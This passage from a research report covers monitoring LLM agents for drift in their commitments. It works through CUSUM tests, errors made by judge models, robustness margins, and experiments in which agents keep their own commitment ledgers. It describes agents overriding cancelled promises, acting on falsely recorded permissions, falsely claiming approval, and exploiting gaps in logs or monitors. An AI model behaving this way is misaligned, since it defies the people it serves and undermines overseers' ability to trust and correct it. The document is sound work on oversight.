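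Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both the character and the auditor. After every reply, the auditor checks for contradictions with the ledger, broken commitments and player actions that the narrator ignored. If a second check confirms a conflict, the game ends. Otherwise the auditor adds the new facts to the ledger and strikes out obsolete ones, and the game continues for up to 100 turns.

| Narrator | Average turns | Contradicted a fact (%) | Broke a commitment (%) | Ignored the player (%) |
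|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 65 | 47 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66 | 54 | 11 |

A single reply can have several kinds of conflict, so some rows add up to more than 100%. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its games were still free of conflict after 20 turns. All six narrators satisfied fewer than 14% of their commitments on average, partly because most games ended long before the story could reach its goals. A human author who narrated the *Iron Man* game handled all 19 of the player's interventions and met every goal, so the task is possible in at least that game.

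Some of the difficulty comes from the hostile player. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns instead of 22 and broke a commitment in 9% of games instead of 26%. It still contradicted facts almost as often, in 56% of games instead of 60%. The cooperative figures are the better guide for an inbox assistant, because most of its users are not trying to trick it.

The auditor's reliability was mixed. Ma and colleagues had three models audit GPT-4o-mini. The auditors found contradicted facts in similar shares of games (60%, 64% and 67%), but they found broken commitments in 26%, 32% or 41%, depending on the auditor. Human experts reviewed 100 final results and disputed only four, all about facts. This is good evidence that false alarms were rare, but weaker evidence about conflicts the auditor missed earlier in a game, because the experts reviewed the final results. A missed conflict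 could also distort later checks, since the auditor takes each new fact from the narrator's own reply and judges later replies against it.

One type of failure resembles a reinterpreted constraint. After a player had identified a suspect, the narrator claimed that the suspect had never been at the scene, contradicting an established fact. The ledger exposed the change because the narrator could not alter it. An assistant that falsely claimed the user had approved a deletion would likewise contradict the outside record.

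Ma and colleagues also tested HiAgent, a version of GPT-4o-mini that organises and summarises its own memory. Under the same auditor, HiAgent broke a commitment in 4% of games, compared with 26% for the plain model, but it ignored the player's action in 38% of games, compared with the plain model's 13%. The researchers suspect its summaries turned concrete actions into vague descriptions. An inbox assistant with this kind of memory might keep to last week's ban on deletions but overlook the approval the user gave a minute ago.

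## Can a series of yes-or-no checks reveal gradual drift?

A commitment monitor checks whether a commitment was kept or violated. Drift is a trend, so no single verdict can show it. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), for example, reports which contract failed and which action was involved. Finding out whether violations are becoming more common requires a further calculation on the verdicts.

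If the monitor checks one constraint at every opportunity, it produces a sequence of zeros and ones, where 1 means a violation. For example, if an assistant rarely exceeds its word limit, the sequence is mostly zeros. As the assistant drifts, ones become more frequent, so a program can look for drift by testing whether the probability of a violation has risen.

### The cumulative-sum test

The standard test for detecting gradual drift is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), the earlier method used only the latest measurement, so it was slow to detect small changes. Page's test adds up evidence from past and current measurements. Hospitals later adopted a version for yes-or-no outcomes to check whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable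 level, as *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) recounts.

Suppose an agent violates a constraint with probability p₀ before it drifts and p₁ afterwards. A violation is then p₁/p₀ times as likely after the change as before it, and a compliant step is (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) times as likely. For a series of independent steps these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The program gives step n the score

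wₙ = ln(p₁/p₀) for a violation, or ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a compliant step.

A high total means that p₁ explains the recent steps better than p₀ does. The program doesn't know when the drift began, so it needs the highest total over every possible starting point. It can find this with a single running score that starts at zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + wₙ).

If the total, S, would fall below zero, the steps so far are evidence against drift, and the program resets S to zero. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen threshold, h.

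For an illustration, take the ban on bullet points in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, which Mistral Large 3 broke in 27% of reports at turn 5 and 67% at turn 16. These rates come from separate sets of 30 conversations, so they do not describe one agent whose rate jumped from 27% to 67%. With p₀ = 0.27 and p₁ = 0.67, each violation adds ln(0.67/0.27), about 0.91, and each compliant report subtracts about 0.79. An invented series of ten reports would give these scores:

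| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.03 | 1.94 | 2.85 | 3.76 |

The program raises an alarm at the tenth report if the threshold is 3, and would need two more violations to raise one if the threshold is 5.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. Srivastava, Pasqualetti and Bullo (2012), in *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection*, give the usual approximations for both:

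detection delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D₁

time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D₀

Here D₁ is the average rise in the score per step after the change, before any reset to zero, and D₀ is the average fall per step before the change. In the example, D₁ is 0.67 × 0.91 − 0.33 × 0.79, or about 0.35, and D₀ is about 0.33. The approximations ignore overshoot, which is how far the score lands past the threshold when it crosses it. Overshoot matters with steps as large as 0.91, so the table also gives results from a step-by-step calculation that includes it.

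| Threshold | Delay, approximate | Delay, with overshoot | Between false alarms, approximate | Between false alarms, with overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 reports | 8.5 | 48 reports | 135 |
| 5 | 12 reports | 14 | 426 reports | 960 |

All these figures are averages, and they assume that steps are independent, both rates are known, the rate changes all at once, and the score is zero when the change occurs. Under the first three assumptions, no other test with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, a result Veeravalli and Banerjee credit to Moustakides.

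If an assistant wrote 20 such reports a day, a test with a threshold of 5 would catch drift within a day and raise a false alarm about every seven weeks. But if the user had ten constraints, each with its own test, a false alarm would occur about every five days.

### Small changes, slow changes and the starting rate

A rise in violations from 27% to 67% is unusually large. By the same approximations, a test designed to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, with a threshold of 3, would need about 46 replies.

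Gradual drift delays the alarm further, because the test is designed for a sudden jump. In the bullet-point example, the score tends to fall while the violation rate is below about 47%, since the compliant reports outweigh the violations. An agent whose rate rose gradually from 27% and stopped at 40% would take roughly 65 reports to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 5, compared with 12 for the full jump. A programmer could design the test for a smaller change, but it would then respond more slowly to a large one.

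The program also needs a starting rate, and an incorrect one can delay detection. In simulations from *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), a CUSUM with the wrong settings took an average of 487 observations to detect one of the changes.

With language models, there may be no stable period from which to estimate the starting rate. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM and four other detectors on 100-turn conversations in which models had to track quantities such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. The decline began before any detector could establish a baseline. In most configurations, no threshold held false alarms on accuracy to the 5% target,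 because accuracy had also collapsed in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour.

The user can easily avoid this problem by choosing an acceptable rate, as hospitals do, instead of having the program estimate one. If the user accepts overlong replies 5% of the time, a test that starts from 5% will also flag an assistant that has exceeded the limit in a steady 27% of its replies since the first day.

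A week of complicated questions could also produce more overlong replies without any change in the assistant, because complicated questions are harder to answer briefly. Similarly, a hospital's failure rate can rise because its patients are more ill, and *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM that gives each patient a separate expected failure rate. A program could use a higher expected violation rate for questions with several parts, if it had enough past replies to estimate that rate.

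### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations treat every verdict as correct. This is reasonable for a word count, but if a second language model judges whether each reply is professional, some of its verdicts will be wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of compliant replies it passes.

Suppose 2% of replies are unprofessional, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are violations, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 compliant replies. The judge classifies about 95% of replies correctly, but 49 of its 67 flags, or 73%, are false because compliant replies outnumber violations 49 to 1.

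The judge also distorts the violation rate. If θ is the true rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the rate that the judge reports is

r = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c),

which follows the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). In the example, a true rate of 2% appears as 6.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to reverse the distortion, using a sample of replies that people have labelled to estimate s and c:

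θ = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This gives the right average but cannot identify which alarms are false. Drift also remains harder to detect. If the true rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported rate would rise only from 6.7% to 8.4%. A CUSUM with a threshold of 3 would need about 260 replies to detect the doubling if every verdict were correct, but about 950 with this judge's verdicts.

A change in the judge can look like drift in the agent. If an update lowered the judge's specificity from 95% to 90%, the reported rate would jump from 6.7% to 11.6%, a larger increase than if the true rate had tripled. The program should therefore use the same version of the judge for all the rates it compares, or have a new version re-score old replies.

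Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges erred independently and the program went with the majority, the share of false alarms would fall from 73% to about 27%. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of several judges based on the same Qwen3 model were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so a vote among them is hardly better than one verdict. The correlations were lower for MiniMax judges, at 0.66 to 0.71.

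The judge may also have the same blind spots as the agent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one agent handed work to another. When both ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. This is a good reason to choose a judge based on a different model from the agent's, although the experiment did not involve judging.

### One deletion, few chances and clustered violations

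Even with perfect verdicts, the test suits only constraints that an agent can break a few times without much harm. In the bullet-point example, an alarm requires at least four violations at a threshold of 3 and six at a threshold of 5. With "delete nothing until I approve", at least four messages would be deleted before the first alarm. The user needs an alarm at the first violation here, and detecting a trend adds little.

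Other constraints, such as the summary for Alice, come up too rarely for the checks to reveal drift quickly. If the user has the inbox sorted once a week, a delay of 12 checks lasts 12 weeks.

Şenol derives a formula for how large a change a program can detect with few observations. Suppose it looks at the last W verdicts from each of m conversations and raises an alarm if the share of correct ones falls below a threshold. The smallest drop that it can reliably detect is

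δ = (z₁₋ₐσ₀ + z_bσ₁) / √(mW),

where a is the accepted probability of a false alarm and b the required probability of detection. The z terms are the matching values of the normal distribution, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single verdict before and after the drop. If an agent normally complies 80% of the time, a program that looks at the last 20 verdicts, with a = 5% and b = 80%, can detect a drop of 24 percentage points in one conversation. Checking repeatedly creates more chances for false alarms, and allowing for 67 checks raises the figure to 38 points.

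Şenol simulated the actual detectors and found that the smallest drop they could detect in one 100-turn conversation was about 50 points. Combining six conversations lowered this to 20 points, and combining 18 lowered it to 10. A company that runs thousands of assistants could therefore find out that its model drifts after 50 turns, while one user with one assistant might never have enough data. Combining conversations from many assistants would not reveal drift that occurred only in that user's assistant.

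Gaps in the log also lengthen the delay. Srivastava and colleagues show that if a program observes each step with probability q, the expected delay is 1/q times as long, so checking a quarter of all replies turns a delay of 6 into 24. This assumes that the unobserved steps resemble the observed ones, but an assistant that deletes messages through a script may do so exactly where the log has a gap. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes programs that reconstruct missing actions from the observed ones, which helped them detect significantly more violations. Similarly, a mail monitor could compare an earlier and a later copy of the inbox and treat any message that has disappeared as deleted.

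A more basic problem is that an agent's steps are not independent, because a model may imitate its own earlier violations. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 27% of the time overall, but 60% of the time right after another violation. The probability that four violations in a row, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 3, begin at any given step is then 5.8%, compared with 0.5% if the steps were independent. These alarms are false because the agent's overall rate never changes, and they are far more frequent than the table predicts.

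Statistical tests can allow for dependence between checks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing for a change in the probability of each result given the earlier ones. For a word limit, this could mean keeping separate violation rates for replies that follow a violation and replies that don't. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a test that doesn't assume independence and stays valid however often someone looks at the results. However, it tests whether an agent's reliability reaches a required level, not whether that reliability has changed. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a related method to the scores from a verifier, a model that checks an agent's work as it proceeds.

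### Measuring how close the agent comes to the limit

An agent can also move towards a limit without crossing it. Replies of 70, 85 and 98 words each score zero, as would three replies of 40 words. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that yes-or-no contracts suit language models badly because the models' inputs and plans are inherently approximate.

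Signal temporal logic offers an alternative. Engineers use it to specify how a measured quantity, such as a robot's position, must behave over time. Besides a verdict, it gives each rule a robustness value, written ρ, for how far the quantity is from breaking the rule. For a rule that a value v must not exceed a limit ε, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives

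ρ(v ≤ ε) = ε − v.

The value is positive when a reply satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. With a 100-word limit, the assistant's replies compare as follows.

| Words in reply | 70 | 85 | 98 | 110 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | 30 | 15 | 2 | −10 | −30 |

Robustness falls from 30 to 2 before the first violation. A reply of exactly 100 words would have a robustness of 0. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 0 as inconclusive, but this reply would be a violation because the user asked for "under 100" words.

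For a rule that must always hold, the logic takes the lowest robustness over the whole period. After a 130-word reply, that value stays at −30 or lower, however short the later replies are. A program should therefore test the separate values for each reply to detect drift.

A CUSUM can detect drift much sooner from word counts than from violations alone. Suppose reply lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 words, and their average rises from 80 to 90. By the same approximations as before, a CUSUM with a threshold of 3 takes about 18 replies to detect the change from violations and about 9 from word counts. If the average rises from 50 to 60 instead, violations are so rare that the CUSUM needs about 400 replies to detect the change from them, but it still needs only about 9 with word counts.

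That second alarm might be useless, though. The user allowed replies of up to 99 words, so an assistant whose replies grow from 50 to 60 words has broken no rule and may be getting longer questions. A shrinking margin is a reason to look at the replies, but it doesn't show that the assistant has broken its commitment.

A deadline also has a margin. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a temporal form of robustness, which measures how much delay is possible before a rule is broken. If Alice's summary arrives 50 minutes before the deadline one week, then 30, then 5, the user can expect a late summary soon. But margins in words and minutes can't be compared until someone chooses a conversion rate between them.

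Some constraints have no natural margin. The assistant has either deleted a message or it hasn't. It could still push against the ban by asking the user to approve larger and larger batches with vaguer descriptions. A program could record the size of each batch, but only if somebody thought of this beforehand. For "keep it professional", a judge could grade each reply on a scale like the one in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, which gives a lower grade even when a reply only stretches a constraint. Such grades reintroduce the judge's errors, including any change in its standards over time.

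### Combined drift scores

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides an agent's rules into hard constraints, which it must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent meets its contract if, with probability at least p, it never breaks a hard constraint and recovers within k steps whenever its compliance with the soft constraints falls more than δ below full compliance. This definition can miss gradual drift. For example, an assistant that goes from exceeding its word limit in every tenth reply to exceeding it in every third still meets the contract, because it recovers at the next reply each time.

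Bhardwaj therefore adds a drift score, which Bhardwaj and colleagues set out in full:

D = 0.6 × (1 − compliance) + 0.4 × JSD(recent actions, reference actions).

Compliance is the weighted share of constraints that the agent satisfies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the agent's recent mix of actions differs from its mix in a session where it followed the rules. Bhardwaj regards violations as a late sign of drift and a change in the mix of actions as an early one.

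In tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is a weak comparison, since an agent without a contract has no rules to check its behaviour against.

The early sign is also ambiguous. Suppose 90% of the inbox assistant's actions in the reference session were labelling messages and 10% were sending replies. It now does equal amounts of each because the sorting is nearly finished. The divergence is about 0.15, so the drift score is about 0.06 even if the assistant has followed every instruction. An assistant with the usual mix of actions that broke a tenth of its equally weighted constraints would get the same score. Someone who saw only the combined score could not tell the two apart, so the violations need a separate count.

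*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an even broader score, the Agent Stability Index, with 12 components, such as whether an agent gives similar answers to equivalent questions and uses its tools in the same order as before. But an agent can be consistently wrong. In Şenol's conversations, the similarity between GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, so a program that treated similar answers as a sign of health would have reported an improvement.

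## Does a commitment ledger kept by the agent itself help?

The monitors and statistical tests described so far keep their records outside the agent. An agent could instead keep its own commitment ledger, a written list of what it owes, to whom, and which commitments are still in force. This is simpler to build, because the agent updates the list as it works and nobody has to write formulas or label events. But the agent decides what goes into the list, and it can get this wrong.

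In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues tested such a ledger and used the theory of social commitments to define the right response in each case. Their agent is an assistant that a team shares in a company chat channel. Alice asks it to book a meeting room called Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the agent promises to. Later, someone tries to cancel the booking. The agent answers other people's questions for a while, and then an automatic message announces that the agenda is final. The agent must now decide whether to book the room. It has the tools to keep its promises, so they are not empty in the sense of *Empty Commitments*.

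### Standing and rank

Anyone in the channel can write "don't book Maple", but only someone with standing can release the agent from its promise: Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, or someone company policy authorises. Standing is specific to each promise, so the same colleague may be able to cancel the room but not a report that the agent owes to somebody else.

Other research settles such conflicts by rank. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, instructs an assistant to follow the user with more authority whenever two users disagree. Under that rule, Alice's manager could cancel her booking, but a junior colleague she had put in charge of it could not. The rule of standing reverses both outcomes, unless the policy specifies otherwise.

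The experiment has fifteen situations, in which "Alice" is whoever made the request.

| What happens after the promise | Situations | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | 1 | Carry it out |
| Alice cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it |
| A colleague whom Alice named cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Drop it and tell Alice |
| Alice's manager cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Keep it |
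| Another colleague cancels, directly or with a hint | 2 | Keep it |
| A bot cancels | 1 | Keep it |
| The manager or a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled | 2 | Ask Alice |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead after all | 1 | Drop it |
| A colleague claims, truly or falsely, that the action is impossible | 2 | Check the claim |

An agent can make two opposite errors here. In an override, it carries out a promise after someone with standing has released the agent from it. In an unauthorised release, it drops a promise because of a message from someone without standing, and does not ask Alice first. A test that measured only one of these errors could give a perfect score to an agent that ignored who was speaking, because an agent that kept every promise would never make an unauthorised release, and one that dropped every promise at the first objection would never override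 anyone.

Wei and colleagues combined the fifteen situations with eight kinds of task, three wordings of each, two delays before the final announcement (one step or twenty) and two versions of the agent's instructions to make 1,440 episodes. One version of the instructions contained a policy that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel a request. The other contained no policy, and in those episodes the researchers did not score the manager's own cancellations, because a company could reasonably allow them. They used two of the eight kinds of task to tune the prompts, so the results come from the other 1,080 episodes.

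### Smaller and larger models fail differently

The six models tested were four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of the GPT-5.6 series and Luna as the fast, low-cost model, and the newer names presumably follow the same pattern. Only GPT-6.1 Sol used any reasoning before it answered.

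The table gives percentages of episodes, first without the policy and then with it. The column for forgotten promises covers cases where nobody cancelled anything.

| Model | Forgotten promises | Overrides | Unauthorised releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8, 6 | 67, 62 | 18, 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8, 6 | 53, 43 | 19, 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64, 67 | 32, 25 | 61, 56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31, 25 | 4, 8 | 64, 21 |
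| GPT-6 Luna | 36, 28 | 21, 49 | 58, 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17, 17 | 0, 0 | 28, 1 |

The first column, where nobody objected, is a necessary baseline because a model that drops a promise after a colleague's message may just have forgotten it. Llama lost 61% of its promises after a message from someone without standing and 64% when nobody had objected, so it was forgetting them rather than obeying the message. Some of the apparent forgetting comes from a flaw in one task, which asked the agent to post an announcement without supplying the text. Sol always asked for the text, never received it and so never posted, but it forgot no promise in the other five tasks.

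Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly failed by overriding. When Alice cancelled, Qwen typically acknowledged it ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then booked the room a few turns later. The policy hardly helped, since these models didn't need to be told that Alice could cancel. In 14% of the episodes where Alice cancelled directly and the policy was in force, Gemma asked her whether the promise still stood, was told to drop it, and carried it out anyway.

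The larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of episodes where an ordinary colleague directly cancelled it, and Sol did so in 83%. When the colleague only hinted that nobody would need the room, Sol dropped the promise in 22% of episodes, compared with 86% when the hint came from Alice's manager. Sol therefore used rank mainly when the message was ambiguous. The policy corrected most of Sol's errors, raising the share of episodes it handled correctly from 50% to 81%.

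Standing influenced the models, though not reliably. In a statistical analysis of all six models together, having standing multiplied the agent's odds of dropping the promise by about 5.8. Being a person rather than a bot multiplied them by 2.6, and outranking Alice multiplied them by 1.6.

Most models also let a colleague revive a promise that Alice had cancelled. Without the policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague's "go ahead with it after all" in 67% to 100% of episodes, while Sol did so in 8%. Qwen3.5-9B usually acted at once, before the agenda was final, so it ignored both Alice's cancellation and her original condition.

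The effect of a longer delay varied by model. Qwen3.8-27B forgot 22% of uncancelled promises after the short delay and 39% after the long one, while Luna forgot 44% after the short delay and 28% after the long one. The researchers suggest that with more time, a model may forget a wrongful cancellation as well as the promise itself. For drift, this means that task length alone is a poor guide to which error an agent will make.

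### What does the agent need to know?

The agent might lack the rule, lack information about whom it owes, or lose track of whether the promise is still in force. To separate these causes, Wei and colleagues supplied each kind of information in turn, without the policy. They first added the principle that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only that person or someone they name can release it. In a second test, software instead showed the agent an accurate record of the promise and its owner at every step. A third version added the promise's status, which changed from "open" to "released by Alice" when someone entitled to cancel the promise did so. This last record is close to what a commitment monitor would produce from a perfect log.

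The table shows how often each model carried out a released promise, in percent.

| Model | No added information | Principle | Owner | Owner and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 72 | 63 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 46 | 74 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 | 47 | 58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 33 | 37 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The principle and the owner's name mainly reduced unauthorised releases. In Qwen3.8-27B, these fell from 64% to 37% with the principle and to 10% with the owner's name. In Sol, they fell from 28% to 7% and then to zero.

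But the record of the owner made overrides more common in Gemma, Llama and Luna. After Alice had cancelled, it still listed an "open commitment" to her, and the agent acted on that. Only Gemma's increase is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it suggests a risk in storing a user's instructions as a plain list, because an entry such as "Alice wants Maple booked" does harm once it is out of date.

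Adding the status reduced overrides by more than half in the three models other than Llama that made many of them. Llama's drop rate was only five points higher when the speaker had standing than when the speaker didn't, and no added information made it override less. Adding the status didn't always work in the other models either. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 24% of released promises even though its context included a line naming who had released them, and it still obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" in 89% of episodes.

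### A ledger that the agent writes

A working assistant has nobody to supply a perfect record, so the researchers had five of the models write their own. They left out Sol, which had no overrides to correct. One tool added a promise and its owner to the ledger. Another changed a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold, and had optional fields for a note and for who caused the change. The instructions required the agent to record every promise and every change, but didn't specify who may release a promise. The software displayed the ledger again after each new message.

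It also wrote the entry for the promise to Alice, so the experiment tests whether an agent keeps an existing entry up to date, not whether it notices that it has taken on a commitment.

The table compares results from the main experiment with results using the ledger, both in percent and without the policy. The figures for unauthorised releases are net of each model's rate of forgetting, so they can be negative. The last column shows how often the agent recorded a message as a release when the sender had no standing.

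| Model | Overrides, no ledger | Overrides, ledger | Unauthorised releases, no ledger | Unauthorised releases, ledger | False releases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 6 | 9 | 67 | 67 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 4 | 11 | 55 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24 | −3 | 16 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 0 | 33 | 48 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 0 | 22 | 31 | 42 |

Overrides almost disappeared in every model except Llama. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma did better with their own ledgers than with the accurate status record, which had left them with override rates of 24% and 32%. Writing an entry may commit a model to it more firmly than reading one. The ledger may also have made these models more likely to drop promises in general, which lowers overrides automatically. Unauthorised releases rose in all five models, and by 58 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B. Agents that had a ledger but no rule about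 releases wrote down whatever the last speaker had asked for and then followed it.

Strict accuracy accounts for both errors. It is the share of episodes in which the agent responded correctly, which includes asking Alice or checking a claim when necessary, and telling her when it dropped her request because of a colleague she had named or a real obstacle.

| Model | Neither (%) | Ledger only (%) | Policy only (%) | Both (%) |
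|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 33 | 44 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 35 | 59 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 39 | 63 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 43 | 49 | 83 |

The ledger alone noticeably helped only Luna. The other models mostly made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. The policy alone helped all five models more than the ledger alone did, and the combination worked best. With both, Luna recorded no false releases and Qwen3.8-27B recorded them in 1% of cases. Luna's 83% is slightly above what the flagship Sol achieved with the policy alone, so a ledger looks like a simple way to improve a model that can use it. Only Luna's gain from adding the ledger to the policy is clearly larger than the uncertainty.

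Llama gained five points. It recorded 97% of genuine releases without the policy but still carried out 24% of released promises, so a correct entry did not always change its behavior. Even with the policy, it recorded a false release in 68% of cases.

Letting a model reason before it acts had a similar effect to the ledger. Without the policy, reasoning reduced overrides from 67% to 33% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% in Gemma, and again raised unauthorised releases. With the policy, Qwen3.5-9B reached 60% strict accuracy with reasoning and 48% with the ledger, while Gemma reached 65% with reasoning and 67% with the ledger. Many agents now reason by default, so a ledger may help them less than it did in these tests. Wei and colleagues did not report a test that combined reasoning with the ledger.

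### Other evidence on records that agents write

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared a ledger written by the agent with an accurate checklist supplied by software. The agent managed a purchasing project with 10 or 15 steps. The user asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one partway through, and sometimes mentioned a finished step in a way that could be mistaken for a new request. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have and no others, and repeated a finished step only when the user explicitly asked.

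Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of the 10-step projects when it had only the conversation, 55% with the checklist and 70% with its own ledger. On one set of 15-step projects, the success rates were 50%, 59% and 79%. These results seem to support the idea that writing a record influences an agent more than reading one.

But the ledger's lead over the checklist depends on how the researchers counted mistakes. In the main scoring, they counted a reply as a repeated step if it quoted the step's code and the new order number, even when the agent was explicitly refusing to repeat the step. When they excluded such refusals, the lead shrank to two or three points, with the ledger at 81% and the checklist at 79% for 10 steps, and 80% and 77% for 15. The evidence that a self-written ledger beats an accurate checklist is therefore weak. Under the main scoring, the ledger clearly beat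 the bare conversation in projects of both lengths, but the checklist did so only in the 10-step ones.

The agent also did not always follow its ledger. When it wrongly repeated a requested step, the ledger already listed that step as done in 24 of 26 cases in the shorter projects and in all 20 cases in the longer ones.

On PM-Bench, the simulated week of postponed tasks described earlier, the agent's own ledger did worse than a software-maintained record. Qwen3-235B scored 0.71 with its own ledger and 0.77 with the software's record, and a smaller Qwen model scored 0.66 and 0.72. Zhang and colleagues think the agent's ledger missed updates over the 80 steps. Managing an inbox for weeks is probably closer to this test than to a single purchasing project.

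*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents follow mistaken records. One model read a company's history, including permissions that people had granted, narrowed or revoked, and wrote a memory from it. A second model then received a request with only that memory to guide it. In one example, an approver allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited the permission to lunches. A purchasing system later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the first model added refreshments to the permission, although the system had no authority to grant anything.

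When the first model updated structured records bit by bit, the records falsely permitted up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. The second model acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the faulty record and changed nothing else, the second model took the unauthorised action in 1 of 390 trials. This shows that the faulty record caused the violations. The ledger experiment provides less direct evidence of this because the same model wrote the ledger and saw the conversation.

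The remedy was also less dependable than the policy in Wei and colleagues' test. An instruction to record only permissions from an authorised approver reduced unauthorised actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance. But in cybersecurity tasks it raised them from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the model more often produced updates in an invalid format. The software rejected those updates, so revoked permissions stayed in the record.

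Rebuilding the memory from the complete history at regular intervals worked better, reducing the average across the three areas from 27.7% to 4.3%, but the model that wrote the memory needed up to three times as many input tokens. New errors could also enter as soon as incremental updates resumed. The agent's own activity can introduce errors too. When Cerruti and colleagues added the agent's log of its decisions to the history, the first model created 171 permissions based only on that log, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content.

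Existing memory software does not reliably remove outdated permissions either. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems for agents and found that all of them sometimes returned revoked facts. The problem continued after an agent wrote to the memory itself, and querying the same memory again did not provide an independent check.

### From promised actions to prohibitions

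The ledger experiment differs from an ordinary inbox in that its channels and replies were scripted and in English, only Alice ever answered a question, and the episodes lasted 10 or 29 steps. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether the agent had asked Alice about a cancellation, and it agreed closely with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.94). They agreed less on whether the agent had properly told her about a dropped promise (a kappa of 0.64). Sol was more lenient than the annotator on this question, so some of the strict accuracy figures are probably a little too high.

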